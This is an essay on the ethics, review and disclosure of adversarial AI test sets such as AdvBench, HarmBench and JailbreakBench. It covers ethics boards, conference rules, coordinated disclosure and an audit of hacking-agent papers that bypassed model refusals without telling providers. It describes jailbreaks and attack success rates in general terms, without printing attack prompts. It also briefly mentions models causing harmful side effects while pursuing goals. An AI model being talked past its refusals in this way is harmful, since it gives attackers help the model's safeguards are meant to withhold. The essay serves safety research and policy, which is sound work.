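# Ethical review, research purpose and disclosure in building adversarial AI test sets

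## What an adversarial test set contains and who can review it

An adversarial test set is a collection of requests or tasks used to find out whether an AI system will give harmful help. A tester gives each item to a model, records the answer, and counts how often the model refuses. The items must ask for things a model should withhold, such as help with fraud, violence or weapons. Building a set therefore means producing material that can distress the people who write and read it, and attackers might use some of it. Universities and other institutions have long had procedures for research that could hurt someone. These procedures were developed for medical experiments and, later, for software bugs, and they only partly fit test sets.

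The practice comes from red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US military used the term as early as the 1960s, when it modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. Computer security adopted the idea, and it later spread to AI with chatbots. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) dated the red teaming of language models to the launch of ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

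An adversarial test set is a fixed list of prompts, whereas red teamers adapt their attacks to the weaknesses they find. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, notes that a fixed list allows comparison because every model faces the same prompts, but is harder to update. A fixed list is also easy to copy, and any risk it carries is passed on with each copy.

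### The parts of a set and the people they can hurt

The core of an adversarial test set is a collection of harmful requests, each asking for help that the system should refuse. Sets vary widely in size. AdvBench, from 2023, has 500 adversarial strings by the count of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, while a proof of concept that the MLCommons group released in April 2024 had more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm, according to Ofcom. A bare request usually gives an attacker little, because anyone who wanted that help could have written it themselves. But a request may contain technical detail while asking for more, or it may name a real person, such as the target of a smear, who then appears in a public file without having agreed to it.

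The people most exposed at this stage are the writers. Feffer and colleagues found three kinds of red team in the six exercises they studied: handpicked experts, crowds from online work platforms or live events, and language models. Having a model do the writing spares human writers, but someone still has to read the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), whose experiments were simulations without human participants, notes its authors' own exposure to accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. It warns that people who review automated red teaming face much the same exposure as those who attack models by hand.

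Many sets add wording meant to get a request past the model's refusal, and an input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Of the 22 practitioners in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study, 20 thought of red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. This group emphasized attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw out the forbidden answer. A high success rate also makes the wording risky to publish, because an attacker can attach a working jailbreak to requests the testers never thought of. Testers call a jailbreak universal if it works across many kinds of request. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the word differently in *FLARE-AI*, where a "universal flaw" is one that affects many AI systems at once. Both put the public and developers at risk, and some of those developers may not know that a test took place.

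A test set needs reference answers or grading rules to score a model's answers, and the two differ sharply in risk. Unlike the request itself, a correct reference answer to a request for dangerous instructions contains those instructions. This can make it the most sensitive item in the package, especially in biology, where specialists speak of information hazards. A grading rule can reveal much less, since it may only describe what a harmful answer would look like.

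The grading scheme also determines what counts as harm. HH-RLHF, an Anthropic set from 2022, relies on human preferences, whereas HarmBench, from 2024, uses a standard list of categories such as violence, hate and self-harm. A harm the scheme leaves out goes uncounted, so a good score may falsely reassure the people affected by that harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that most sets rely on English prompts and that institutions in the Global North make the overwhelming majority of them.

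Model outputs are the part of a test set whose contents nobody knows in advance. If the safeguards fail, an output may contain the very material they exist to withhold. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reproduces only enough of such an output to show that the technical detail was there. Graders have to read the rest, and Ofcom counts distress to testers among the limitations of red teaming. Ofcom also lists a legal limitation. Possessing or making child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK, so a firm that tested directly for it would risk prosecution.

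Test sets for agents, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, also include a simulated environment with invented mailboxes, websites or accounts for the agent to act on. The danger depends less on how the task is worded than on how well the builders have isolated the environment. If they overlook a live connection, the agent can harm the owner of whatever system it reaches, who never took part in the research.

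### What triggers review by an ethics board

The main American regulation on research ethics is the Common Rule, which dates from 1991 and was heavily revised in 2017. It governs federally supported research on human subjects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). It works mainly through ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs) in the United States. A board must approve the research plan and normally requires researchers to obtain participants' informed consent.

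Whether a project needs that approval turns on two definitions. HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), the regulatory text from the Department of Health and Human Services, defines research as "a systematic investigation", including development, testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator, professional or student, gathers material in either of two ways:

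- The investigator obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyses them. Interaction includes communication and personal contact.
- The investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information or samples that identify the person.

Most published test sets would easily meet the definition of research, since their makers want findings that apply beyond a single occasion. But they usually don't involve a human subject, which is the other definition. A researcher who writes a harmful request, sends it to a model and reads the reply has obtained information about the model rather than about a person, even if the reply is appalling.

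A small change in design can bring human subjects back into a project. Suppose a team pays people to write attacks. If it only collects the text, one can fairly argue that the writers are workers supplying material. If it also records their backgrounds, surveys their mood or compares how they work, it is gathering information about them through interaction, and they become subjects. For borrowed data, the question is whether it includes identifiable private information. One of the practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had worked with a team that collected forum discussions where anonymous users traded ideas on taming a chatbot. Whether those users count as subjects depends on whether the posts were private and whether a researcher could readily work out who wrote them.

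Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had approval from their own IRB because they were interviewing people. Ethics boards therefore review interviews about how people write harmful requests, but mostly do not review the writing itself.

A study with human subjects does not always need a full review. The regulations exempt certain categories of study, and a board can waive informed consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal. HHS defines minimal risk as harm or discomfort no more likely or greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. An afternoon of mild insults probably meets that definition, but weeks of reading about abuse would be less likely to.

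Even when a board reviews a test set, federal rules limit what it may consider. Under the approval criteria, which Michigan State University reprints, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A stranger's later misuse of a published jailbreak is arguably such an effect. Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022), in *Broadening the Ethical Scope*, interpret the rule as excluding risks to society in general, including use by malicious actors. They also report that many boards decline to review AI research that does not directly involve human subjects.

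The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a federal committee, has argued that review boards should also consider people who face a study's risks without being its subjects, such as research staff, bystanders and communities. The regulations contain very little about these people. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) recommends that boards identify such risks, try to reduce those that are more than minimal, and consider involving other offices of the institution when research staff are at risk. The graders of a test set are staff of this kind. The recommendation is only advice, though, and it concerns boards that are already reviewing a human-subjects study. Where research uses data that identifies nobody, SACHRP leaves it to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors to address harm to groups.

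Britain has no exact counterpart to the Common Rule. UK universities run research ethics committees under their own policies and their funders' terms, so a committee can review a project that has no human participants if the university's policy allows it.

### Principles for harm that falls outside the study

Computer security researchers faced this problem before AI researchers did. They studied malicious software and criminal networks, and had seldom recruited the people at risk. David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally led the writing of *The Menlo Report* (2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded. It builds on the Belmont Report of 1979, the founding American text on the ethics of medical and behavioural research, but bases ethical review on whether an activity could harm humans, even if it has no human subjects. Under the Menlo Report, researchers should first identify the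 stakeholders, including users, network owners and malicious actors who read the published results.

*The Menlo Report* keeps Belmont's three principles and adds a fourth. None of them mentions AI test sets, but each has a fairly direct application:

- Respect for persons covers voluntary participation, informed consent and regard for people whom the research affects without targeting them. A team would tell writers and graders what they are going to read, let them stop, and keep real people's names out of the requests.
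- Beneficence means maximising probable benefits and minimising probable harms. The team would ask of each part of the set whether the measurement needs it, and what it would give to an attacker.
- Justice concerns the fair selection of subjects and a fair spread of burdens and benefits. The worst material should not all go to the lowest-paid graders.
- Respect for law and public interest requires legal diligence, transparency and accountability. The team would check the law and the model's terms of use before testing, and afterwards explain its methods and answer for them.

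The fourth principle calls for transparent methods, but *The Menlo Report* warns in its discussion of malicious actors that published details of a vulnerability can become a blueprint for widespread harm. These aims conflict directly in a test set, because the material others need to reproduce a result is often what an attacker would want.

*The Menlo Report* recommends no means of enforcement, but Levi and colleagues describe a scheme at Stanford that has one. Under the university's Ethics and Society Review, researchers receive grants from a large AI institute there only after they have described their project's main risks to society and addressed a faculty panel's comments. This happens before the research starts, while the design can still change. Stanford University reports that dual use, meaning that the same work can serve both protection and attack, was among the issues the panel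 identified most often. Every researcher surveyed or interviewed was willing to submit again, and 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). The interval is wide, and researchers' opinions of the process do not show that it averted any harm. However, a panel like this could review a test set that involves no human subjects, which an IRB would probably decline to review.

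### Coordinated disclosure, from software to models

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is a separate tradition that deals with the weaknesses testing uncovers. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* defines the process as gathering information from finders, coordinating its sharing among the parties concerned, and disclosing the vulnerability and its remedies to stakeholders, including the public. The center also describes the process more simply, as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

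Typically the finder reports the fault privately to the company that makes the program, which reproduces it and writes a patch. The two sides agree on an embargo, a limited period in which the finding stays private, and the details become public once users can protect themselves. Publishing too early helps attackers exploit the fault while users have no remedy, but never publishing leaves users unaware of it and gives the company little reason to hurry.

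The arrangement depends on having a specific flaw to fix and a date when the fix will be ready. In ordinary software, the flaw is in a piece of code, and once the company replaces that code, the old attack fails on every updated machine. A language model's refusals come from training and depend on billions of numerical weights, so there is no faulty line for an engineer to correct. More training or an extra filter may block the wording a tester reported, but the underlying weakness can remain after the embargo ends, and a rephrased jailbreak may still get through.

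Models with downloadable weights are even harder to fix. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reports tests of five such models and includes a commitment to notify their developers before releasing the material it withholds. This gives the developers a warning, but they cannot fix copies already on other people's machines.

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, and an incident as a real event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a violation. Under this definition, a model's failure to refuse in a test is a flaw even if nobody has been harmed. Company policies cover such flaws unevenly. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) extracted 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities from vendors' disclosure policies and found jailbreaks among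 them 11 times. Vendors consistently accepted reports on some kinds of model vulnerability and fairly often excluded others.

Developers who receive a flaw report do not by default pass it on to other developers, so anyone who finds a flaw that many models share has to notify each developer separately. Longpre and colleagues judge AI flaw reporting to be "decades behind" software flaw reporting.

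### Who builds test sets, and who oversees them by default

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified 107 red-teaming data sets and repositories. Universities alone produced 39 of them, universities and companies together 34, companies alone 19, and open-source communities 15. The search covered public platforms, so it missed those that companies and governments keep private, and their true share is surely larger.

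A university team usually has access to an ethics board, and federally supported, non-exempt research with human subjects requires the board's approval. The Common Rule doesn't require this of a company spending its own money. Some companies set up reviews anyway. Microsoft has run a research ethics program since 2013 that takes a broader view of harm than an IRB does, though Levi and colleagues call that breadth rare. A joint project may bring in the university's board, at least for the parts with human participants. Nonprofit evaluators, which test other organisations' models, are in much the same position as companies. They arrange any review themselves unless federal money or a partner's rules require a board.

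Federal agencies follow the Common Rule in their own research on human subjects, but HHS does not count some activities as research. These include "authorized operational activities" in support of intelligence, homeland security, defence or other national security missions, and each agency decides which activities qualify. An agency that tested a model's knowledge of weapons as part of such a mission could do so outside the human-subjects rules, however many people took part.

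Independent researchers, who have no university, company or government behind them, have the least oversight and support. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed an entrepreneur and a high school student, among others, about creating their own data sets. *The Menlo Report* counts independent researchers among its intended readers, but they are not obliged to follow it. They are also unlikely to have a legal department to consult when a company's terms forbid adversarial testing and it offers no safe harbor (a promise not to sue or suspend researchers acting in good faith). If they submit their work to an academic conference, its reviewers may be the first outsiders with the power to object on ethical grounds. But as Levi and colleagues point out, conference requirements take effect only at the end of the research, when the test set already exists.

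## Ethics rules at research conferences and what papers report

### The Minnesota patches

In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, banned all code contributions from the University of Minnesota. Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student there, and Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor, had sent the kernel's developers patches they knew were flawed to see whether an attacker could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software that way. The developers who read the patches had not agreed to take part in an experiment. According to a MetaFilter post, *How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021), the researchers and their ethics board had apparently concluded that this was not human experimentation.

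A board could reach that conclusion by treating the study as research on a review process rather than on individual reviewers. But the process consisted of people reading code, and the experiment took up their time. Wheeler (2021), writing on a security mailing list that April, also objected to the timing, saying that the researchers ran the experiment before they consulted the board, which then approved it anyway.

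The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading security conference, had accepted the paper. Four researchers took their concerns to the conference's chairs in November, months before the ban. One of them, commenting under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), wrote that any harmful effect of an experiment without consent is unethical, including wasted time. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper after the ban.

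The ban rested partly on a misunderstanding. *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, a Slashdot post by destinyland, quotes an account from the Linux news site LWN that the immediate trigger was a buggy patch from another Minnesota developer, who was running an experimental code-analysis tool. Kernel developers wrongly suspected that the deliberate sabotage was still going on. So some of the harm fell on colleagues who had no part in the study, and a review of risks to human subjects would not normally pick up that kind of harm.

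The computer science department halted the research and, in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project and the extra work it had caused. The review board had only settled a question of definitions, and its decision protected neither the developers nor the university. The researchers still needed someone to ask whom the experiment would burden. Conferences are one place where that can happen, and since 2022 the S&P call for papers has provided for a research ethics committee.

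### What the four security conferences require

The four most influential conferences in academic computer security are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Each publishes its ethics rules in its call for papers. For 2026, USENIX has the most detailed rules. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* refers authors to the USENIX rules for guidance, while IEEE S&P and NDSS have their own shorter rules.

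| | USENIX | IEEE S&P | ACM CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics section | Every paper | Every paper, but it may read "None" | Papers with potential ethical concerns | Optional |
| Stakeholder analysis | Expected, unless authors justify another approach | Not specified | By reference to USENIX | Not specified |
| Weighing of harms | Reasons for doing the research and, separately, for publishing it | Not specified | Balance of risks and benefits | Authors must anticipate harm from the research and from its publication |
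| Mitigations | Steps taken, plus any harms left unmitigated | Steps to protect participants and people identifiable in data | Steps taken to minimise harm | Authors must address the harms they anticipate |
| Telling vendors of vulnerabilities | On discovery, unless authors can justify a delay | By the rebuttal deadline, with rare exceptions | Named as one way to reduce harm; details by reference to USENIX | Report it or discuss a plan, if the impact may be high |
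| Power to reject | Yes, without review if the statement is missing or inadequate | Yes, and an ethics committee may recommend it | Yes, without review if a required section is missing | Yes, regardless of scientific merit |

The differences matter most when authors see no ethical problem with their paper. At USENIX they must still go through the people and organisations their work might affect, including the research team and society at large. At S&P they can write one word in the ethics section, and at NDSS they can leave it out, which the 2027 call still allows. S&P and NDSS each have a committee, drawn from the program committee, to examine doubtful papers, but it looks only at those a reviewer has flagged, so a problem that the authors don't mention and the first reviewers miss gets no further review.

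All four conferences treat an ethics board's approval as only part of deciding whether research is ethical. IEEE S&P's call for papers, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, tells authors whose work may put people at risk to disclose whether each author's institution approved the work or waived review. They must also discuss how they treated participants "and others who might have been affected", a phrase that would cover the Linux developers even if they were not human subjects. ACM CCS says board approval is "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient", and NDSS warns that an exemption may not be enough. USENIX says ethics boards "are not expected to understand computer security research well". It tells authors without access to a board, including many independent researchers, to say so.

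Several of the USENIX guidelines fit adversarial test sets closely, although the organisers wrote them for security research in general. The guidelines give research on hate speech as an example of work that can harm the team doing it. Authors should explain what they did about such risks and show that the team's most junior members could make their own decisions. A team that tests a live service must consider the burden its queries place on the provider and whether a smaller experiment would do. Citing earlier studies that did the same thing is not a sufficient defence. USENIX also tells authors that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do the research, or not to publish it.

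USENIX and CCS also have rules that favor disclosure. Both want reviewers to have the code and data behind a paper, at submission or, for CCS, within three days of it. Authors can withhold material if they explain why, and both conferences accept as a reason the risk that attackers will use a method too early. But USENIX accepts a paper only on the condition that any artifacts submitted with it remain publicly available. A team that uploads its complete test set for reviewers has therefore committed to publishing it. The team has to decide what to withhold before it submits, which is earlier than many teams would think about release.

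### The NeurIPS checklist

Machine learning researchers who build test sets may submit to NeurIPS, one of their field's main conferences, instead of a security venue. NeurIPS authors complete a checklist, giving a short answer and a justification for each item. One item is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Another is whether it describes the risks to study participants, whether the researchers told them of those risks, and whether an ethics board approved the work. Neither item covers telling a developer about a flaw or requires the weighing of harms that USENIX expects.

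Three papers show how much the answer to the ethics-approval question depends on the institution. *JailBound* (2026), on jailbreak evaluation, answers that the question does not apply because the work involves no human-subjects research. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives the same answer, although people annotated material for it. It explains that the annotators rated rewritten policies and the clarity of public test items, that the researchers collected no personal data from them, and that the institution's guidelines do not require review of such paid work. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of the advice that models give, answers yes. A departmental ethics committee at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev approved its study with outside raters.

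The instructions under the question limit "not applicable" to papers with neither crowdsourcing nor human-subjects research, but they also allow for procedures that vary between institutions and countries, so all three answers may be correct under local rules. This is a problem for test sets because a paper can answer "not applicable" without further detail. The same answer could cover graders who spent weeks reading violent or abusive outputs and annotators who checked sentences for clarity, and a reader of the checklist could not tell which.

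### What 54 papers on attacking agents reported

In *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2026), Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of TU Wien checked what authors write in practice by auditing 54 papers that introduce autonomous hacking agents. In these systems, a language model chooses and carries out the steps of an attack on a real or simulated computer. The risk of misuse is plain because anyone who obtains such a system can use it against a target whose owner never agreed to a test.

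Happe and Cito searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, and found 215 candidate papers, of which 35 met their criteria. Many papers in the field exist only as preprints, so the researchers also checked 186 works citing two early, influential papers and kept another 19. They then drew up eleven dimensions for coding the papers, top-down from the principles of *The Menlo Report* and bottom-up from the 2026 conference rules. Happe coded every paper and discussed the difficult cases with Cito. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, coded the papers again from the same codebook, and the two researchers reviewed every disagreement.

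| What Happe and Cito looked for | Papers reporting it, of 54 unless stated |
|---|---|
| Discussion of ethics | 37, of which 20 had a titled section |
| Stakeholders and how they benefit | 54, of which 30 named two or more |
| Both good and bad consequences | 24, of which 4 weighed them and stated a decision |
| Dual use | 31 |
| Effect of better models in future | 9, of which 2 mentioned greater potential for abuse |
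| Protection of the experiment and its immediate target | 49 |
| Ethics review | 1 of the 10 where it seemed relevant |
| Disclosure of new software vulnerabilities | 1 of the 1 that found any |
| Telling the model's provider about bypassed safeguards | 0 of 9 |
| Withholding or gating release for security reasons | 4; another 21 published their code and 6 printed attack prompts without the full code |
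| Advice for defenders | 17, of which 4 gave advice specific to AI attackers |

The main result is that far more papers mentioned dual use (57%) than reported a concrete countermeasure (15%, or eight papers). Countermeasures included disclosing a vulnerability or a bypass, restricting access for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Precautions such as isolated test networks appeared in 91% of the papers, but these protect the laboratory, not people who are later attacked with a downloaded copy.

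Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, 52% offered at least generic defensive advice, such as ordinary system hardening, compared with 9% of the rest. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Concrete countermeasures appeared in 23% of the papers that recognised dual use and 4% of the rest, but in a sample this small that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

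The often-quoted ratio of roughly four to one depends on how one counts the 23 of 54 papers that gave no information on whether their system was available. Happe and Cito did not count this as a countermeasure, since an author may not have bothered to publish the code. They also did the most charitable count, which treats every unexplained absence of code as deliberate, generic advice as a countermeasure, and protecting one's own laboratory as a sign of awareness of dual use. On those assumptions, 52 papers recognised the danger and 38 acted on it, a much smaller gap.

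The finding on bypassed safeguards is the most relevant to people who write jailbreaks for a test set. Nine papers described bypassing a model's refusals to make it carry out the attack, and none reported telling the model's provider. Three others reported contacting providers about dangerous capabilities observed in their models, so contact was evidently possible. Happe and Cito think researchers now see the bypass as a by-product of getting the agent to work, hardly worth reporting. That seems to me to fit the papers, though it is a guess about the researchers' motives.

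The audit measures only what papers report, and a team may have written to a provider without mentioning it. Happe and Cito also co-wrote five of the 54 papers, including one of the two used to start the citation search, so they were partly assessing their own work. The most important limit is that they excluded benchmarks and capability evaluations, the categories to which most adversarial test sets belong. The 15% figure may not apply to those test sets, because a list of harmful requests is not a working tool like a hacking agent.

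Disclosure also works differently for a benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that a benchmark publicly compares systems, whereas an ordinary vulnerability report concerns a single defect. Readers need the methods and evidence to trust the comparison, but publishing exact prompts and reusable templates makes misuse easier. It also makes the benchmark less reliable, because developers may train on them. The paper proposes publishing aggregate results and giving the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers.

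### Four ethics statements from 2026

Four papers from 2026 show the range of current practice. Two are on getting past models' refusals, and two are on other kinds of attack.

- Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, notified OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic before submitting the paper. They released their attack templates with the harmful requests removed, and put the models' raw answers in an encrypted archive for reviewers.
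- *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports notifying three security teams on the same day, with a 90-day embargo on the exploit details. Google's reward program declined the reports it received, and the other two teams had not yet responded.
- Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, an independent researcher's study of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, notified no vendor, on the grounds that the general strategies were already public and no new technical vulnerability had emerged. The successful prompts are available only on request.
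- *ScrambleMark* (2026), a paper on defeating the hidden marks that identify synthetic speech, reports telling every affected vendor before release. An ethics board approved its study with volunteer raters in advance.

Each statement is reasonably candid, but two leave an awkward question about release. Wang and colleagues removed the harmful requests but released the templates, the part an attacker would lack, while they were still in discussions with the four companies. They argue that defenders need to study the patterns too.

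Owiredu-Ashley withholds the exact prompts because they could help attackers. Prompts that useful would probably also help the companies whose models answered them, even when the general strategy is already known. The same paper lists a model trained to write such prompts among the materials it releases. Owiredu-Ashley does at least give a reason for not notifying anyone, which readers can dispute. None of the nine bypass papers in the audit reported disclosure to a provider, and giving a reason for that would have been an improvement.

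### Will the new rules close the gap?

Happe and Cito predict that the 2026 rules will leave much of the gap open. Authors can meet most of the requirements by describing stakeholders and possible harms, which they already do best. Testing a hacking agent on an isolated network with no human participants does not normally trigger ethics review. Most of the agents reuse known attacks, so there is no new software vulnerability to disclose. Happe and Cito think conferences would have to ask explicitly about release conditions, bypassed safeguards and help for defenders to close the gap.

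The wording of the rules mostly supports them. Even USENIX lets authors list a harm as unmitigated if they explain why they went ahead. None of the four conferences requires accepted papers to include advice to defenders. Several members of the security research community interviewed for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) also warned that over-regulation could encourage mere compliance, such as having a language model write the ethics section.

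Disclosure is the main exception, because authors must do it, not just describe it. The IEEE S&P and USENIX calls for papers don't settle whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, though one added sentence in each would. IEEE S&P applies its rule to "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", and USENIX lists jailbreaks among the attacks on which it welcomes papers. A reviewer could fairly conclude that a team that gets past a commercial model's refusals must tell the developer. An author could reply, as Owiredu-Ashley does, that a variation on a familiar trick is nothing new.

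Three of the four papers above notified vendors, which is mildly encouraging. But the main contribution of all three is an attack, which would have been hard to overlook. The audit found the omission in papers where the bypass was only a means to another end. A fair test would apply Happe and Cito's published codebook to papers submitted under the new rules and count such incidental bypasses separately.

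Even a good result at the four conferences would cover only part of the field. According to the audit's list of venues, only one of the 54 papers, PentestGPT at USENIX Security in 2024, had appeared at any of them. The others came out in journals, at smaller conferences or only as preprints, where they are subject to the publisher's ethics rules, if it has any. Some of the preprints may still appear at one of the four conferences.

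## Harmful requests published in full by university groups

Happe and Cito excluded benchmarks from their audit. University researchers have often published every harmful request in the benchmarks they build, and three test sets from 2023 and 2024 did much to establish this practice.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI, built the earliest of these sets, AdvBench, to measure their own automated attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* as a common standard because they had counted at least nine different testing setups in earlier papers. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign led that project, and Andy Zou, who was first author on the AdvBench paper, took part. *JailbreakBench*, by Chao, Debenedetti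 and colleagues (2024) at the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI, added a public archive of jailbreaks and models' answers to them.

| | AdvBench | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 500 requests and 500 harmful statements | 510 requests, 110 of them with an image | 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic |
| Source of the requests | An "uncensored" language model, imitating examples the researchers wrote | The researchers, guided by a summary of four AI companies' use policies | 55% new, 27% from HarmBench and an earlier competition, 18% from AdvBench |
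| Told beforehand | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic | Nobody, going by the impact statement | "Leading AI companies", not named |
| Published | Requests, statements and attack code | Requests and code, then attack wordings | Requests, code, attack wordings and models' answers |
| Held back | Most attack wordings and the most dangerous parts of answers | Risky details in the requests, and the text of copyrighted works | Nothing mentioned |

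Zou and colleagues were not entirely consistent about what they withheld. In the main text they avoid quoting attacks in full, and they cut detailed instructions from the sample answers. But their appendix prints several complete attacks along with commercial chatbots' complete answers. Those answers contain little anyone could act on because the request was so broad.

HarmBench became more open after its release. Mazeika and colleagues first published the requests and the code, after removing any details they thought an attacker could use. For requests to reproduce copyrighted works, they released only cryptographic hashes, which let a program recognise a text without containing it. Chao and colleagues note in a correction that the HarmBench team has also offered the wording of its attacks for download since 26 February 2024.

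None of the three ethics statements mentions approval by an ethics board. In the NeurIPS checklist, Chao and colleagues mark the question about human participants as not applicable, although three experts read and labelled 200 jailbreaks and the answers to them. Their response is probably correct under the American definition of a human subject.

### The argument for open release

Taken together, the three papers make a case for publication that rests on four premises:

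- A request is not an answer, so publishing it does not give anyone the dangerous thing it asks for.
- The information is available elsewhere, and so are the means of attack.
- Other researchers need the same material to reproduce a result.
- Defenders gain more from publication than attackers do.

Each premise is fairly convincing when the release is a plain list of requests. All of them are weaker, some more than others, when the release also includes working attack wordings or model answers.

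### A request is not an answer

This holds for most requests in these sets, which are one sentence long. But HarmBench also has 100 "contextual" requests, which come with background text for the model to work from, so the trimming mattered. Mazeika and colleagues say the trimming left the material useless to malicious actors, but they report no test of that.

AdvBench's 500 harmful statements are examples of what a model should never write, such as threats and expressions of prejudice, rather than requests. They average 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too short to instruct anybody, but they can upset a reader.

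At least one later researcher judged some requests too sensitive to print. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack wordings and the descriptions of two test objectives, and offers summaries only to verified AI safety researchers.

The premise does not hold for model answers, which JailbreakBench publishes. Its grading rule makes this worse. HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the answer is a clear attempt to help, even if the computer code in it doesn't work. JailbreakBench requires specific harmful details, so the answers it marks as successes are more informative. The danger was probably still small, because specific answers can be wrong and the models used (Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) were all weak by the standards of 2026. A team that published a current model's answers could not assume the danger would be small.

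### The information is available elsewhere

Of the three groups, only Mazeika and colleagues have tested this. One of them took 20 random requests from each of three sets and spent ten minutes looking for the answers on Google. That person found answers to 50% of the AdvBench requests and 55% of those from MaliciousInstruct, another older set, but to none of HarmBench's contextual requests.

The experiment was small and had one searcher. Finding none out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and a patient searcher would find more than a hurried one. Still, the result suggests that roughly half of AdvBench is "available elsewhere", which is much less than the phrase implies.

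The HarmBench team wanted contextual requests where a model would add to what a search engine offers, because those show whether refusals matter. The better a test set meets this aim, the less its makers can justify publishing the answers by saying that search engines already provide them. Mazeika and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded considerably more often on contextual requests than on ordinary ones.

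Chao and colleagues apply the premise to attack wordings too. They argue that the code for most attacks is already public, so malicious users can produce the wordings themselves. Yet they justify their archive partly on the grounds that the wordings are hard to obtain, since many papers withhold them and websites that collected them have gone offline. Both can be true because producing a wording takes work. One attack in their comparison averaged about 256,000 queries against each of two open models. Ready-made wordings save both researchers and attackers this work.

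Under this argument, each release can also help justify the next. Zou and colleagues published their attack in 2023 partly because hand-written jailbreaks were already widespread. In 2024, Chao and colleagues pointed to the attack code that had since become public. *REPRO* (2026), which describes a newer automated system, cites the wide availability of manual methods and simpler automated ones. Each of these judgments may be right about the extra harm of one more release, but none of the groups is responsible for the combined harm.

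Zou and colleagues called the direct added harm small only "for the time being" and expected the risks to grow as AI systems began to act autonomously. That has happened, and Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety ranking of current models, refers to recent incidents in which models caused harmful side effects while pursuing goals people had given them. A team that relies on the 2023 argument should at least make the case again for 2026.

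### Others must be able to reproduce results

Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the answers models were allowed to give could change an attack's measured success rate by up to 30%, and earlier papers had not standardised this setting. Without shared requests and settings, a reader cannot tell whether one attack is stronger than another or one model safer.

But researchers need different material for different purposes. To compare how often two models refuse, they need the requests and the grading rule, while checking a claim about an attack requires its wordings or the code that produces them. Model answers are useful for checking the grader. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic graders with human labels on 300 examples and found agreement ranging from 56% to 91%, with the lowest for the simple rule that Zou and colleagues had used with AdvBench. This is a good scientific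 reason to share model answers, although a vetted group could do the checking.

Attack wordings also lose value as evidence once published. After Chao and colleagues released theirs, one attack's success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. In their main results, the rate was 47% for GPT-3.5 and 4% for GPT-4, so any real drop must have been on GPT-3.5. The JailbreakBench documentation warns against judging a model or a defence by the stored wordings alone, because a serious attacker would adapt.

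Published requests can also become less useful as tests if developers train on them. HarmBench reserves 410 of its 510 requests for final testing and forbids tuning on them, but the file is public, so developers must be trusted to comply. For this reason, some later test makers keep held-out items private.

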